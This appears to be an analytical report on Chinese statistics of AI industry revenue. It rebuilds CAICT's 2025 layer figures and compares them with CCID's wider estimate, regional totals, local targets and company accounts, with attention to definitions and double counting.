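CAICT's statistics divide the industry into a foundation layer, a model layer and an application layer. The model layer includes development frameworks, the software for building and training models. CAICT has not listed the products that belong in each layer. The closest official description is in the government's guide to AI standards, which puts computing power, algorithms and data in the foundation layer. The guide has four layers because it separates frameworks from models.

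The guide's list of planned standards gives a better idea of the goods. On the supply side, it includes AI chips, sensors, accelerator cards, servers, computing centres, and data services such as collection and labelling. Its "intelligent products and services" include robots, vehicles, mobile devices, computer-generated "digital humans" and platforms that sell access to models over the internet. These platforms could equally belong in the model layer, and CAICT has not said where it puts them.

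CAICT also defines its categories differently within a single publication. In its January 2026 report, the chapter on applications uses the guide's four layers, but the pages on investment put models in the foundation layer with computing and data. AI phones and computers appear twice, first as computing equipment and later as consumer hardware. Their place in the revenue figures is clearer, because TechNode's account of the 2024 data puts both in the application layer, along with connected vehicles. The "foundation layer" in CAICT's investment figures differs from the one in its revenue figures, so dividing one figure by the other would be misleading.

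### Rebuilding the 2025 total

For 2024 CAICT published an amount in yuan for each layer. For 2025 it published only growth rates and rounded shares, which China Daily carried in August 2026. Multiplying the 2024 amounts by the growth rates gives the missing figures:

Foundation: 309.9 × 1.59 ≈ 492.7 billion yuan

Models: 31.5 × 2.89 ≈ 91.0 billion yuan

Applications: 566.5 × 1.22 ≈ 691.1 billion yuan

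These add up to about 1,275 billion yuan, 40 percent more than 907.9 billion, which agrees with CAICT's overall growth rate. The total is about 178 billion dollars at 7.1429 yuan to the dollar, the average exchange rate for 2025 in the National Bureau of Statistics' annual communiqué.

CAICT also gave each layer's growth for 2024 (54, 18 and 13 percent). Dividing each layer's 2024 amount by one plus its growth rate gives the amount for 2023.

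| Layer | 2023, calculated (billion yuan) | 2024, published | 2025, calculated | Calculated share of 2025 | Published share of 2025 | Share of the 2025 increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | 201 | 309.9 | 493 | 38.6% | 38% | 50% |
| Models | 27 | 31.5 | 91 | 7.1% | 7% | 16% |
| Applications | 501 | 566.5 | 691 | 54.2% | 55% | 34% |
| Total | 729 | 907.9 | 1,275 | | | |

The calculated shares are within a percentage point of the published ones. Rounding in the growth rates does not fully explain the difference, since it could raise the application share to at most 54.4 percent, and CAICT published 55. CAICT may have adjusted its 2024 figures slightly before calculating the new shares. The difference is too small to matter for most purposes, but it is a reason not to quote the calculated amounts to the nearest billion yuan.

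The 1.2 trillion yuan figure is a minimum, so applying the published shares to it gives wrong results. For example, it would put the foundation layer at 456 billion yuan, an increase of 47 percent, but CAICT reported growth of 59 percent.

### Where the growth came from

The foundation layer accounted for half of the increase in 2025, about 183 billion of 367 billion yuan. Models accounted for about a sixth and applications for about a third. In 2024, the foundation layer accounted for roughly 61 percent of that year's increase and models for less than 3 percent.

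Over the two years, applications fell from 69 percent of the total to 54 percent, while the foundation layer rose from 28 to 39 percent. Revenue from applications grew by 22 percent, and much of the rest of the growth came from sales of the equipment and services needed to run AI. The industry's 40 percent growth therefore doesn't mean that customers bought 40 percent more AI products. The 2025 figures don't show whether the equipment will lead to more application revenue later or whether operators bought more of it than they will be able to use profitably.

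The model layer grew 189 percent, but from only 31.5 billion yuan. It is also somewhat unclear what the layer includes. In its January report, CAICT expected outside customers to use about 2,000 trillion tokens on Chinese public clouds in 2025, compared with IDC's count of 114 trillion for 2024. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, and cloud companies usually charge for models by the token. By these figures, usage grew more than 17-fold, while revenue in the model layer nearly tripled.

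At an illustrative price of 3 yuan per million tokens, 2,000 trillion tokens would bring in 6 billion yuan, about 7 percent of the layer's 91 billion. At 10 yuan, they would bring in 20 billion. So either most of the layer's revenue comes from something other than selling tokens on public clouds, or the layer includes work that other analysts would class as software services. CAICT's report mentions two likely sources of this other revenue. Banks, government bodies and hospitals want models installed on their own systems, and the developers of free, openly available models charge for technical support and custom work.

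### Whole price or AI part

Suppose a phone with an AI assistant sells for 4,000 yuan. An estimate could include the full 4,000 yuan, only the part buyers pay for the AI features, or nothing if the assistant runs on a remote server and belongs to another company. Including only the part paid for AI makes the most sense in principle, but it is the hardest to do because the assistant has no separate price.

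The seven invented companies used earlier to show how company counts vary also show how much the total depends on which revenue is included. Their combined revenue was 27 billion yuan, of which 6 billion came from AI. Including the full revenue of every company with any AI sales gives 27 billion yuan. Including only AI sales gives 6 billion. Including the full revenue of only those companies that earn most of their money from AI gives 4 billion.

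CAICT has not said which rule it uses, but its totals are too small to include connected cars at full price. According to the statistics bureau's communiqué, China exported 8.32 million cars in 2025 for 1,018.3 billion yuan, or about 122,000 yuan each. China made 16.5 million new-energy vehicles that year. If only half of them counted as "connected", they would be worth about 1 trillion yuan at that price, well above the 691 billion yuan for the entire application layer. Export prices differ from domestic prices, but not by enough to explain the gap.

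A similar test works for phones. In 2024 AI phones went from 3 percent of Chinese phone shipments to 22 percent, according to *移动 AI 时代*, a paper on the website of the mobile industry association GSMA. Assume that Chinese buyers took 250 million phones that year and that an AI phone cost 2,000 yuan, both deliberately low. The additional AI phones would then have been worth:

250 million × 0.19 × 2,000 yuan = 95 billion yuan

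The application layer grew by only about 65 billion yuan in 2024. If CAICT counted AI phones at full price, the rest of the layer would have had to shrink by 30 billion yuan, but CAICT said that AI computers and cars were also driving growth. Either CAICT counts only part of each phone's price, or it counts far fewer phones as AI phones than are counted in the shipment figures. The second is quite possible, because the industry had not agreed on what an AI phone was. CCID began its April 2025 report on AI phones, *人工智能手机产业研究报告*, with a section on how to define them, and said it hoped to bring the industry closer to a consensus.

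If CAICT does include part of the price, the size of that part matters a great deal. All the cars China made in 2025 would be worth about 4.26 trillion yuan at the average export price. Counting 1 percent of that as AI would add 43 billion yuan to the total, and counting 5 percent would add 213 billion. The 170 billion yuan difference is nearly half of the AI industry's reported growth for the year. Raising the percentage slightly as cars gain more AI features would be reasonable, but it would look like rapid growth even if car sales stayed flat.

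Some of the products that officials mention most often add little to the total. At the January press conference, Vice Minister Zhang said that more than 1.78 million pairs of smart glasses shipped in the first three quarters of 2025, nearly 80 percent of them AI glasses, according to the transcript in China Electronics News. At an assumed 2,000 yuan a pair, the AI glasses would be worth less than 3 billion yuan. The weekly digest *网信产业动态周报* (2026) reports an IDC estimate of 5.74 billion yuan for the 2025 market for industrial robots with "embodied" AI, meaning AI that controls a physical machine. Together, the glasses and robots would make up little more than 1 percent of the application layer.

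### Chips counted again in servers and cloud services

The other problem is that companies in the AI industry are often each other's customers. The table extends the earlier example of a chip company and a server maker to the rest of the chain and shows one year's sales at each step. All the amounts are invented, and the companies are assumed to buy nothing beyond what is shown.

| Seller | Buyer | Sales (million yuan) | Layer |
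|---|---|---|---|
| Chip company | Server maker | 60 | Foundation |
| Server maker | Cloud company | 100 | Foundation |
| Cloud company | Model developer | 30 | Foundation |
| Model developer | App company | 40 | Models |
| App company | Households and businesses outside AI | 55 | Applications |

Total sales are 285 million yuan. This total counts the chips again in the price of the servers, the cloud services again in the price of the model, and the model again in the price of the app. Value added is 60 + 40 + 30 + 10 + 15 = 155 million yuan. This equals the combined sales to final users of the servers (which national accounts treat as an investment by the cloud company) and the app. Adding up revenue therefore gives a total 84 percent higher than value added.

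An estimator can remove some of this overlap without calculating value added. In the example, excluding chips sold to Chinese server makers would cut the foundation layer from 190 million to 130 million yuan. Excluding sales between layers as well would require more detailed data on who buys from whom than company accounts usually contain.

Company structure can also make the revenue total too low. Some large Chinese groups, such as Huawei and Alibaba, design chips, build servers and run a cloud business. If the first three companies in the table belonged to one group, its consolidated accounts would leave out sales between its subsidiaries and show only the 30 million yuan of cloud services. Total revenue would fall to 125 million yuan, less than the value added of 155 million, because the group built the servers for its own use instead of selling them. In an industry with many separate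 suppliers, the total is more likely to be too high.

CAICT discloses almost nothing about how it calculated the total. Its January report gives no method. The Chinese text of the August statement, as reproduced in the weekly digest, describes the total as reached "by estimation" (经测算) and gives the three layers' names, shares and growth rates. It does not mention how CAICT treats devices, sales between AI companies, exports or companies with several businesses. The January report lists "industry definition and measurement" as a priority for standards, but neither of the two standards CAICT is drafting has a title that suggests a rule for removing double counting.

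The main risk in the foundation layer's figure is double counting, since chips, servers and computing services are successive steps in one chain. The layer's 59 percent growth could also overstate the growth in equipment if more of the work passed through separate companies in 2025 than in 2024, though there is no evidence that it did. In the application layer, the main risk is in how much of a device's value is counted as AI.

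### CCID's 4.77 trillion yuan

CCID, MIIT's other research institute, published a total for 2025 almost four times as large. It presented the estimate at a forum in Beijing on 2 April 2026, as Ma (2026) reported for China Daily in *China's AI core industry to hit 12.6t yuan by 2030*. Three weeks later, CCID's researchers explained their method in China Electronics News, in *智能经济的"五维"架构体系与核心产业规模* (2026).

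They measured the revenue of the "core industries of the smart economy" (智能经济核心产业), which was 4.77 trillion yuan in 2025, up from 2.0 trillion in 2023. Smart product manufacturing accounted for 3.19 trillion of this and smart technology services for 1.58 trillion. Manufacturing alone is two and a half times CAICT's figure for the whole AI industry.

CCID used the government's industrial classifications, including the 2021 classification of the digital economy, and MIIT's reports on the digital industry to choose 12 fields containing 91 classes of business. *数字经济核心产业分类与国际专利分类参照关系表（2023）* (2023) lists the 2021 classification's four groups of core digital industries: making digital products, distributing and servicing them, applying digital technology, and activities driven by data and other digital inputs. CCID graded each of its 12 fields on five levels of "intelligence" and multiplied the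 field's output by the coefficient for its grade.

If the coefficient for the middle grade were 0.5, a field with 1 trillion yuan of revenue in that grade would add 500 billion yuan to the total. The real coefficients, which the article does not give, matter as much as the revenue. If CCID moved the field up to a grade with a coefficient of 0.7, the total would rise by 200 billion yuan without any extra sales.

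Unlike CAICT's published work, CCID's approach has a structure that outsiders can see. It starts from recognised classes of business and deals openly with products that are only partly AI, but it defines AI much more loosely. In the same article, the researchers judged that the smart economy was at an early stage and that most of its value still came from traditional rules and algorithms. They thought the commercial value of tokens and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) was still developing. Most of the 4.77 trillion yuan is therefore revenue from electronics and software with some automation, and much of that revenue would exist without the recent advances in AI.

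CCID's total was about 2.7 times CAICT's in 2023 and 3.7 times in 2025, so no fixed multiplier converts one series into the other. CCID's total grew by 54 percent a year over the period and CAICT's by 32 percent. CCID's faster growth could reflect better sales of smart products, higher grades for existing ones, or both.

CCID's forecasts suggest that regrading, or something like it, is part of the picture. It expects the smart core industries to reach 12.6 trillion yuan in 2030 and 29.6 trillion in 2035, and gives their share of digital industry revenue as 25.1 percent and then 47.7 percent. From these a reader can work out what CCID expects for the rest of the digital industry:

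| Year | Smart core industries (trillion yuan) | Share of digital industry revenue | Implied digital industry revenue | Implied remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.77 | 13.7% | 34.8 | 30.0 |
| 2030 | 12.6 | 25.1% | 50.2 | 37.6 |
| 2035 | 29.6 | 47.7% | 62.1 | 32.5 |

The remainder shrinks by about 5 trillion yuan between 2030 and 2035. Companies will presumably not stop selling phones, software and network equipment, so the forecast must assume that much existing business will turn from ordinary into smart. That is reasonable, but it means that part of the forecast growth comes from relabeling existing business.

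The table's 2025 figures don't match MIIT's. If 4.77 trillion yuan is 13.7 percent of digital industry revenue, that revenue was about 34.8 trillion yuan, but MIIT had announced 38.3 trillion in January. With MIIT's figure, the share would be 12.5 percent. CCID may have used an earlier estimate or left some businesses out of the total, but its article does not explain the difference.

CCID uses both definitions, depending on the subject, so its total is not a challenge to CAICT's. Another CCID team used the narrower core-industry total in its January 2026 article in China Electronics News. The confusion arises mostly in English, where Ma's headline calls the smart economy's core industries "China's AI core industry", almost the same words that English news reports use for the 1.2 trillion yuan. Combining CAICT's 2025 figure with CCID's 2030 forecast would imply growth of 60 percent a year,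 while CCID's own forecast is equivalent to about 21 percent.

### "Key industries + key enterprises"

In 2026, Chinese statisticians presented a third approach that counts companies' revenue directly instead of applying coefficients to whole fields. Zhu and colleagues presented it at a conference of the International Association for Official Statistics in May, in the abstract *Reflections and Practices on Statistical Monitoring of the AI Industry* (2026). A version for the "core" industry followed at a regional statistics conference in Malta in June, titled *Reflections and Practices on Statistical Monitoring of the Core Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2026).

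The June version defines the core AI industry as goods and services that use data as the key input, computing power as the base, and models such as machine learning as the central technology. It divides them into computing services, data services, algorithmic models and intelligent terminals (devices). The measurement then has two steps.

1. The statisticians draw up a catalogue of business classes that belong to the AI industry. Where a whole class belongs, they include every company in it.
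2. They look for companies in other classes that also do AI work, using automated screening and identification by government departments, and assign them to the matching part of the catalogue.

In the invented group, the first step would count the model developer, assuming the catalogue has a class for model development. It would probably miss the chip maker, because most companies that make integrated circuits don't specialise in AI. Like the appliance maker, the chip maker would then be counted only if the second step found it. It is unclear from the abstracts whether a company found by screening adds all of its revenue or only the AI part. For the appliance maker, which gets 1 billion of its 20 billion yuan in revenue from AI, the difference is 19 billion yuan.

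The method suits a statistics office because it starts from a classification and a list of named companies, so a second office could repeat the work and compare the results. It also avoids coefficients for whole fields, which rest on the judgement of whoever sets them. Its weak point is the second step, because screening will more easily find large companies that advertise their AI products than small suppliers that do not, and a local department that wants its area to look strong in AI has a reason to put more companies forward. The abstracts report trial calculations for provinces but give no amounts, so the method cannot yet be used to check the 1.2 trillion yuan figure.

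It also would not remove double counting, since it still adds up companies' sales. To do that, statisticians would need something closer to the satellite account that Peng, Peng and Chen proposed in 2022. A satellite account is a set of tables that regroups figures from the national accounts around one theme, as many countries do for tourism. They noted that ordinary industry statistics cannot isolate AI because it usually reaches customers inside another product, its "carrier". Their version includes supply and use tables, which record who produces each AI product and which industries buy it. An estimator could use these to subtract the chips inside the servers and arrive at value added. The proposal would need far more data than any of the three revenue estimates, and the data would take longer to collect.

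### The total in proportion

The digital industry's revenue of 38.3 trillion yuan is still the fairest official comparison for the AI industry's 1.2 trillion. Using the rebuilt AI total of 1.275 trillion raises the AI industry's share of that revenue only slightly, from 3.1 to 3.3 percent. The AI and digital totals both probably contain some double counting. The comparison is also inexact, because a connected car may add to the AI total even though the car industry is not part of the digital total.

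The digital industry also shows how far a revenue total can exaggerate an industry's share of GDP. Its revenue equals 27 percent of the 2025 GDP of 140.19 trillion yuan. But the value added of the core digital industries was 14.09 trillion yuan in 2024, or 10.5 percent of that year's GDP, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *Value Added of China's Core Industries of the Digital Economy* (2025). The years and definitions differ, but not enough to explain the gap.

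北大汇丰智库 (2026), the think tank of Peking University's HSBC Business School, estimated the information and communications technology industry's value added in 2025 at 15.9 trillion yuan. That is about 42 percent of the digital industry's revenue, although the think tank and MIIT may define the industry differently. If the AI industry had the same ratio, its value added would be roughly 530 billion yuan, or 0.38 percent of GDP. Dividing the rebuilt total directly by GDP gives 0.91 percent.

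The ratio for AI could easily be different. Server makers that buy expensive imported chips add little value in China per yuan of sales, while software companies add much more. At a ratio of 25 to 50 percent, the AI industry's value added would be 0.23 to 0.45 percent of GDP. That range covers only the companies that CAICT places in the AI industry, and leaves out whatever a steelmaker or a bank gains by using their products, which appears in GDP as steel or banking output.

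## Checking the total against local figures and company accounts

China's five leading AI regions together reported more than 2.1 trillion yuan for 2025, while CAICT's national total, calculated from its growth rates, is about 1.275 trillion. Guangdong's and Shandong's figures fit that total, but Zhejiang's, Shanghai's and Beijing's are far too large, probably because those three count more kinds of revenue. Company accounts could provide a second check, by layer of the industry instead of by region.

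### Adding up the five regions

In August 2026 CAICT said that Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Zhejiang and Shandong had more than 80 percent of the industry, China Daily reported. Eighty percent of 1,275 billion yuan is 1,020 billion, so if the five regions measured AI the way CAICT does, their totals would add up to between 1,020 billion and 1,275 billion yuan.

The sum needs one full-year figure from each region, excluding targets and cities whose province is already counted. Both are easy to include by mistake. Shanghai's estimate for 2025 is "over 550 billion yuan", which is also Beijing's goal for 2026, according to *Beijing Strives to Grow AI Industry Scale to over 550 Billion Yuan* (2026), on the city government's website. Guangdong's total for 2024 was 220 billion yuan, according to Guangzhou Daily's *XAIR* (2025). Shenzhen, a city in Guangdong, has almost the same figure for 2025.

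| Region | 2025 total (billion yuan) | Reported growth | Agency that gave the total | Share of 1,275 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhejiang | 713.1 | 20% | Development and reform commission | 56% |
| Shanghai | Over 550 (estimate) | Over 30% | Economy and informatization commission | 43% |
| Beijing | Over 450 | 25.3% (first half) | Science and technology commission | 35% |
| Guangdong | Over 300 | Over 40% | Not named | 24% |
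| Shandong | 128.9 | 39.2% | Industry and information technology department | 10% |
| Sum | Over 2,142 | | | 168% |

Zhejiang's total is in China Daily's *Zhejiang sets 1.2t yuan AI industry target for 2030* (2026), and Shanghai's is in *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026), from the city government. Guangdong's figure is from Hang (2026), *AI产业突破3000亿，广东应如何优化营商环境？*, an interview in the Yangcheng Evening News. Shandong's is from a provincial press conference reported in Tian (2026), *山东人工智能重点企业1124家，上半年实现产业营收850亿元*.

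Beijing's total, like the national one, was first published as an estimate and later reported as a result. In November 2025 the city's AI white paper gave 215.2 billion yuan for the first half and a "preliminary estimate" of over 450 billion for the year, according to Wang and Kang (2025), in *北京AI产业规模今年将超4500亿元*. By June 2026 Beijing Youth Daily's *北京何以打造“人工智能第一城”* (2026) was reporting "over 450 billion" as the outcome. To reach 450 billion from nearly 350 billion in 2024, the industry had to grow by about 32 percent year-on-year in the second half, after 25 percent in the first. That is possible, but the city hasn't published a second-half figure that would confirm it.

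The five regional totals add up to at least 867 billion yuan more than CAICT's national figure. Zhejiang's and Shanghai's totals alone would leave only 12 billion yuan of that figure for Beijing, Guangdong and everywhere else. Neither rounding nor a mistake in one region's figure can explain the gap, because even Zhejiang's whole total is smaller than that.

### Guangdong and Shandong fit the national total

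Hang described Guangdong's 300 billion yuan as about a quarter of the national total, and Tian described Shandong's 128.9 billion as about a tenth. Both shares are correct on CAICT's figures, and the two provinces also reported growth close to CAICT's 40 percent, so they seem to measure roughly what CAICT measures.

That makes them weaker as independent evidence, because the provinces may have taken their method from CAICT, or CAICT may have used their data. CAICT and Shandong's industry department do work together. Qilu Evening News' *山东：一声冲锋号，满目“智”潮升* (2026) reported that they were among the bodies that launched an AI services platform at a conference in Jinan in 2026, but it does not mention them sharing statistics.

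Taking the two provinces' totals as they stand shows how much room is left for the other three:

Lowest: 1,020 − 429 = 591 billion yuan

Highest: 1,275 − 429 = 846 billion yuan

The highest figure assumes that the other 26 provincial-level regions of mainland China have no AI industry. Together, Zhejiang, Shanghai and Beijing reported 1,713 billion yuan, between 2.0 and 2.9 times their possible share of CAICT's total.

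CAICT may have listed the regions by size, though it did not call the list a ranking. Qilu Evening News gives the order in Chinese as Beijing, Guangdong, Shanghai, Zhejiang, Shandong, while official lists usually follow a fixed geographical order that puts Guangdong last of these five. If the list is a ranking, CAICT puts Zhejiang below Guangdong, at less than half of the 713 billion yuan that Zhejiang reports for itself.

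The report behind Guangzhou Daily's article put Beijing, Guangdong, Shanghai and Zhejiang in its leading group, as CAICT does, but had Jiangsu in place of Shandong. It also scored factors such as growth potential and industrial links, so it does not contradict CAICT on revenue. It does suggest that Jiangsu has a sizeable AI industry, which would have to fit into the remaining 20 percent, or at most 255 billion yuan, along with every other region outside CAICT's top five.

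### Wider local definitions

None of the three regions with outsized totals has published a full definition with its figure, so the evidence for a wider definition is indirect. The most specific evidence is from Shanghai. China Daily's *City's economic engine developing rapidly and shows great promise* (2025) describes the city's first-quarter 2025 figure of over 118 billion yuan as the total for AI companies with annual sales of at least 20 million yuan.

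Leaving out small companies should make Shanghai's total lower than CAICT's, not higher. But the description refers to the companies' total, not their revenue from AI. If the city counts everything a qualifying company sells, this could easily outweigh the missing small firms. Counting this way more than quadrupled the total in the invented group of seven companies.

Tianhe, a district of Guangzhou, uses similar wording. The district government's report to the local people's congress, *关于天河区人工智能产业发展工作情况的报告* (2025), gives the "operating revenue" of AI companies above the official size threshold as 53.7 billion yuan in 2024. It does not separate revenue from AI from the companies' other revenue.

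Zhejiang's growth rate is another reason to suspect that it uses a wider definition than CAICT. Growth of 20 percent in 2025 implies a total of about 594 billion yuan for 2024, or 65 percent of CAICT's national figure for that year. If both used the same definition, the rest of the country would have grown from about 314 billion yuan to 562 billion, or 79 percent. None of the other four regions reported growth near that rate. Including established electronics and software businesses, which have been growing more slowly than AI chips or models, would explain Zhejiang's larger base and slower growth.

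The province's total is at least consistent over time. *Zhejiang reports $69b in AI revenue at Wuzhen Summit* (2025) gave 494.4 billion yuan for the first nine months, up 22 percent. The full-year figure leaves 218.7 billion for the last quarter, about 16 percent more than a year earlier by the same subtraction. A strong final quarter is common in business technology, and no sudden jump suggests that the definition changed late in the year.

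The numbers of companies point the same way as the growth rates:

| Place | Companies | Description | Average revenue (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | Over 2,600 | Above the size threshold, 2025 | 85 |
| Beijing | Over 2,500 | "Core", 2025 | 180 |
| Zhejiang | 2,065 | "Core", mid-2026 | 345 |
| Shandong | 1,124 | "Key", September 2026 | 115 |

The averages are rough because they divide each place's 2025 revenue by the number of companies shown. Even so, Zhejiang's average is about twice Beijing's and four times Shenzhen's. Its large total comes from unusually high revenue per company rather than an unusually large number of companies. This would also happen if the province counted more of each company's sales.

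The four company counts add up to 8,289, more than CAICT's June 2026 figure of about 6,600 for all of China, even though the table leaves out Shanghai and most of Guangdong. Local governments therefore use looser rules than CAICT for counting companies as well as revenue. *中国AI产业第一大省，呼之欲出* (2026), a commentary on the news site ifeng, gives the loosest count, with 686,000 "AI-related" companies in Guangdong, about 100 times CAICT's national figure. This looks like the result of a keyword search of the business registry.

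Even Guangdong's total, which fits CAICT's, is hard to reconcile with local figures from within the province. Shenzhen Special Zone Daily's *全链自主创新 全域场景落地* (2026) puts Shenzhen's core AI industry at over 220 billion yuan in 2025. Tianhe's revenue would have been about 60 billion if it grew all year at the 10.9 percent it reported for the first half. Together they make about 280 billion, which leaves 20 billion or a little more for the rest of the province, including Guangzhou's other districts, which have more than half of the city's AI-related companies. The province probably counts less of the revenue of companies in Shenzhen and Tianhe than the city and district do.

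Shandong's local figures are more consistent with each other. Securities Times' *2026年济南人工智能核心产业规模预计达800亿元* forecasts that the core AI industry in Jinan, the provincial capital, will reach 80 billion yuan in 2026, half of the 160 billion that Shandong expects. Qilu Evening News reports that Jinan and Qingdao together account for more than 60 percent of the province's total, which is compatible with Jinan having half.

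### Sales that two places both report

Suppose a group with its headquarters in Beijing sells 10 billion yuan of AI products, 4 billion of them through a subsidiary in Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang. If Beijing uses the group's consolidated accounts and Zhejiang uses the subsidiary's, the two places report a total of 14 billion yuan. If both use the accounts of the local legal entity, they report 6 billion and 4 billion, and no sales are counted twice unless the entities sell to each other.

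None of the published local figures comes with a rule for such cases, so it is unknown how often they occur. If Guangdong's and Shandong's totals are right, double reporting alone could bring the five provinces' combined total down to 1,275 billion yuan only if half of what Zhejiang, Shanghai and Beijing reported was also counted elsewhere. For 1,020 billion, the share would have to be nearly two thirds. Double reporting on that scale is implausible, though a smaller amount is quite likely.

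Trade between regions creates a related problem. If a Shanghai company sells chips to a server maker in Shandong, both regions can report their revenue correctly, but their combined total will still count the chips twice. A national institute could remove some of this overlap, while a province usually cannot track a product after it leaves. This would help explain the gap only if CAICT removes the overlap, and it has not said whether it does.

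### Targets and rankings

Local governments have an obvious interest in large totals, and several have adopted numerical targets for them.

| Place | 2025 total (billion yuan) | Target (billion yuan) | Growth needed per year | Latest reported growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | Over 450 | Over 550 in 2026 | 22% | 25.3% (first half of 2025) |
| Zhejiang | 713.1 | 1,200 in 2030 | 11% | 23.6% (January to May 2026) |
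| Shandong | 128.9 | Over 250 in 2028 | 25% | 34.6% (first three quarters of 2026) |
| Shenzhen | About 220 | Over 300 in 2028 | 11% | – |

Shenzhen aims for a core AI industry of more than 300 billion yuan by 2028 and has a goal of more than 3,000 AI companies (Wang Muguang, 2026, *深圳新目标！到2028年AI核心产业规模超3000亿元*). Beijing's five-year plan calls for a trillion-yuan AI cluster, according to Beijing Youth Daily. Zhejiang's target for 2030 is about as large as CAICT's 2025 total for all of China, but the two figures use different definitions and can't be compared directly.

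The targets are weak evidence that the figures are inflated. Wherever a recent growth rate is available, the industry is already growing faster than the target requires. Zhejiang, for example, needs growth of 11 percent a year and has 23.6 percent, so its officials have little to gain by exaggerating. Guangdong and Shandong are also competing for position, and their totals are consistent with CAICT's. The ifeng commentary describes Guangdong as a province that "always strives to be first" and discusses how far it is from leading the country in AI.

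Shandong's plan also sets a target of more than 10 percent of the national industry by 2028, as the Shandong news service Shandian reported in *财经加点 “言”* (2026). A province that has to report its share of a national total has a reason to keep its own definition close to the one behind that total. Zhejiang's published target is only an amount in yuan, so it lacks that reason, and a wider definition would make its amount look better. This may partly explain why the two provinces' figures follow such different patterns, but no document confirms it.

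In the four regions where the source names the agency, the total came from a body that plans or promotes industry or technology. None came from a statistics bureau, to which companies are legally required to report honestly. The Beijing edition of the national rules on digital-economy statistics, *数字经济统计监测制度* (2026), reprints the articles of the Statistics Law under which a company that files false or incomplete data can be fined up to 100,000 yuan, or up to 500,000 yuan in serious cases.

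Those penalties give companies a reason to report their revenue accurately, but they do little to settle how much of that revenue counts as AI revenue, and there is no agreed way to decide. An agency can therefore raise its total substantially by classifying more companies as AI companies, without anyone filing a false number. Of the three explanations, a wider definition best accounts for the size of the gap, and the targets may help explain why some places adopted a wider definition.

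The regions' own figures add up to more than CAICT's 1.2 trillion yuan, so the comparison gives no reason to think that CAICT's figure is too high, though it doesn't prove the figure right. The regional sum is about 45 percent of the 4.77 trillion yuan that CCID, MIIT's other research institute, estimates using a much wider definition. A region's share of the national industry is meaningful only if the regional and national figures use the same definition. Of the five regions, only Guangdong and Shandong appear to meet that condition.

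### What company accounts would have to show

Company accounts avoid most of these problems because auditors check them and every listed company has to publish them. Analysts could use them to check the 2025 estimates for each layer, which are about 493 billion yuan for the foundation layer, 91 billion for models and 691 billion for applications. The evidence below comes from local and industry figures rather than any named company's 2025 accounts, so it can show only whether the estimates are plausible.

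A proper test would start with large companies from each layer and take only the part of their revenue that belongs there:

| Company | Main business | Revenue to include | Revenue to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambricon | AI chips | Chips and computing systems | Chips sold to server makers in the sample |
| Hygon | Processors | AI accelerators | General-purpose processors, and chips sold to server makers in the sample |
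| Inspur | Servers | AI servers | General-purpose servers |
| Alibaba | Online shopping and cloud | AI services sold to cloud customers | Shopping and ordinary cloud storage |
| Baidu | Search and cloud | AI services sold to cloud customers | Ordinary search advertising |
| Zhipu | Models | Model access and custom work | – |
| MiniMax | Models and apps | Model access, with apps listed separately | – |
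| iFlytek | Speech and education products | Products that depend on its AI | Resold equipment |
| SenseTime | Image recognition and models | AI software, with computing rental listed separately | Resold equipment |

Many companies do not report these categories separately. A cloud company, for example, may report one figure for all its cloud services, which gives only an upper limit on its AI revenue.

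Leaving out chips sold to server makers in the sample avoids counting them twice. Calculating the total both with and without these chips is still useful because CAICT has not said which method it uses. If the total without them came close to 493 billion yuan even though many suppliers were missing from the sample, either CAICT's foundation-layer figure must be too low or CAICT must be using a narrower definition.

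The accounts of listed companies should cover most of the industry. China Daily reported in July 2025 that these companies earned 70 percent of its revenue. If that share held for the full year, the roughly 300 listed companies earned about 893 billion yuan, an average of 3 billion each, and the remaining 5,700 companies earned 383 billion.

Huawei and ByteDance are not listed, so the 383 billion has to include their AI revenue as well as that of thousands of small companies. The amount left for the large private groups depends heavily on the small companies' average revenue. If 5,700 small companies averaged 20 million yuan each, they would earn 114 billion, leaving about 269 billion. At an average of 50 million yuan, they would earn 285 billion, leaving only 98 billion.

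Shenzhen's total also limits how much AI revenue Huawei could have there. The city's AI industry is worth about 220 billion yuan and includes over 2,600 companies above the official size threshold. If each earns at least 20 million yuan, the threshold Shanghai uses, together they earn at least 52 billion, which would leave no more than about 168 billion for Huawei and Tencent, the local industry's leaders according to Shenzhen Special Zone Daily. The limit applies only to what Shenzhen counts, so Huawei's sales through subsidiaries in other cities could add to it.

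### Testing the layers with Shandong's figures

Shandong is the only one of the five regions with published revenue for separate parts of its industry. Haibao News' *Shandong's Intelligent Computing Power Industry Exceeded 70 Billion Yuan* (2025) covers the first nine months of 2025 and also gives 5.026 billion yuan for large models, up 102 percent. Scaling both to twelve months makes it possible to compare them with the national layers:

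| | Shandong, scaled to 12 months (billion yuan) | National estimate (billion yuan) | Shandong's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing, compared with the foundation layer | 93 | 493 | 19% |
| Large models, compared with the model layer | 6.7 | 91 | 7% |
| Everything else, compared with applications | 29 | 691 | 4% |
| Total | 128.9 | 1,275 | 10% |

The pattern is believable. Inspur, one of the largest makers of AI servers, is based in Jinan, and Shandian ranks Shandong first in the world by share of the AI server market, so the province should have more than its usual tenth of the foundation layer. The other 400 billion yuan would have to come from chip designers, other server makers, cloud and data services, and Huawei. Shenzhen's total leaves 168 billion yuan for Huawei and Tencent together. If Huawei had half of that, more than 300 billion would still have to come from other companies.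 That is a lot, but Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang have many of the country's chip and cloud companies.

The 93 billion yuan would be 72 percent of Shandong's whole AI industry, which seems high for a province that also makes smart appliances and industrial software. The computing figure may include ordinary servers that the core total leaves out. If so, Shandong's real share of the foundation layer is lower, and other regions must account for more of the 493 billion.

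The model layer's 91 billion yuan is harder to believe at first sight, because individual models earn so little. Qilu Evening News reports that Shandong's seven leading industrial models, including Inspur's Hairuo and Tianzhi, from the industrial software company Kaos, each earned more than 100 million yuan in 2025. About 910 models would have to earn 100 million yuan each to reach the total, and most models earn much less than the leaders. If the 249 Shandong models that had passed third-party evaluation by September 2025 earned all of the province's model revenue, they would average about 27 million yuan a year each.

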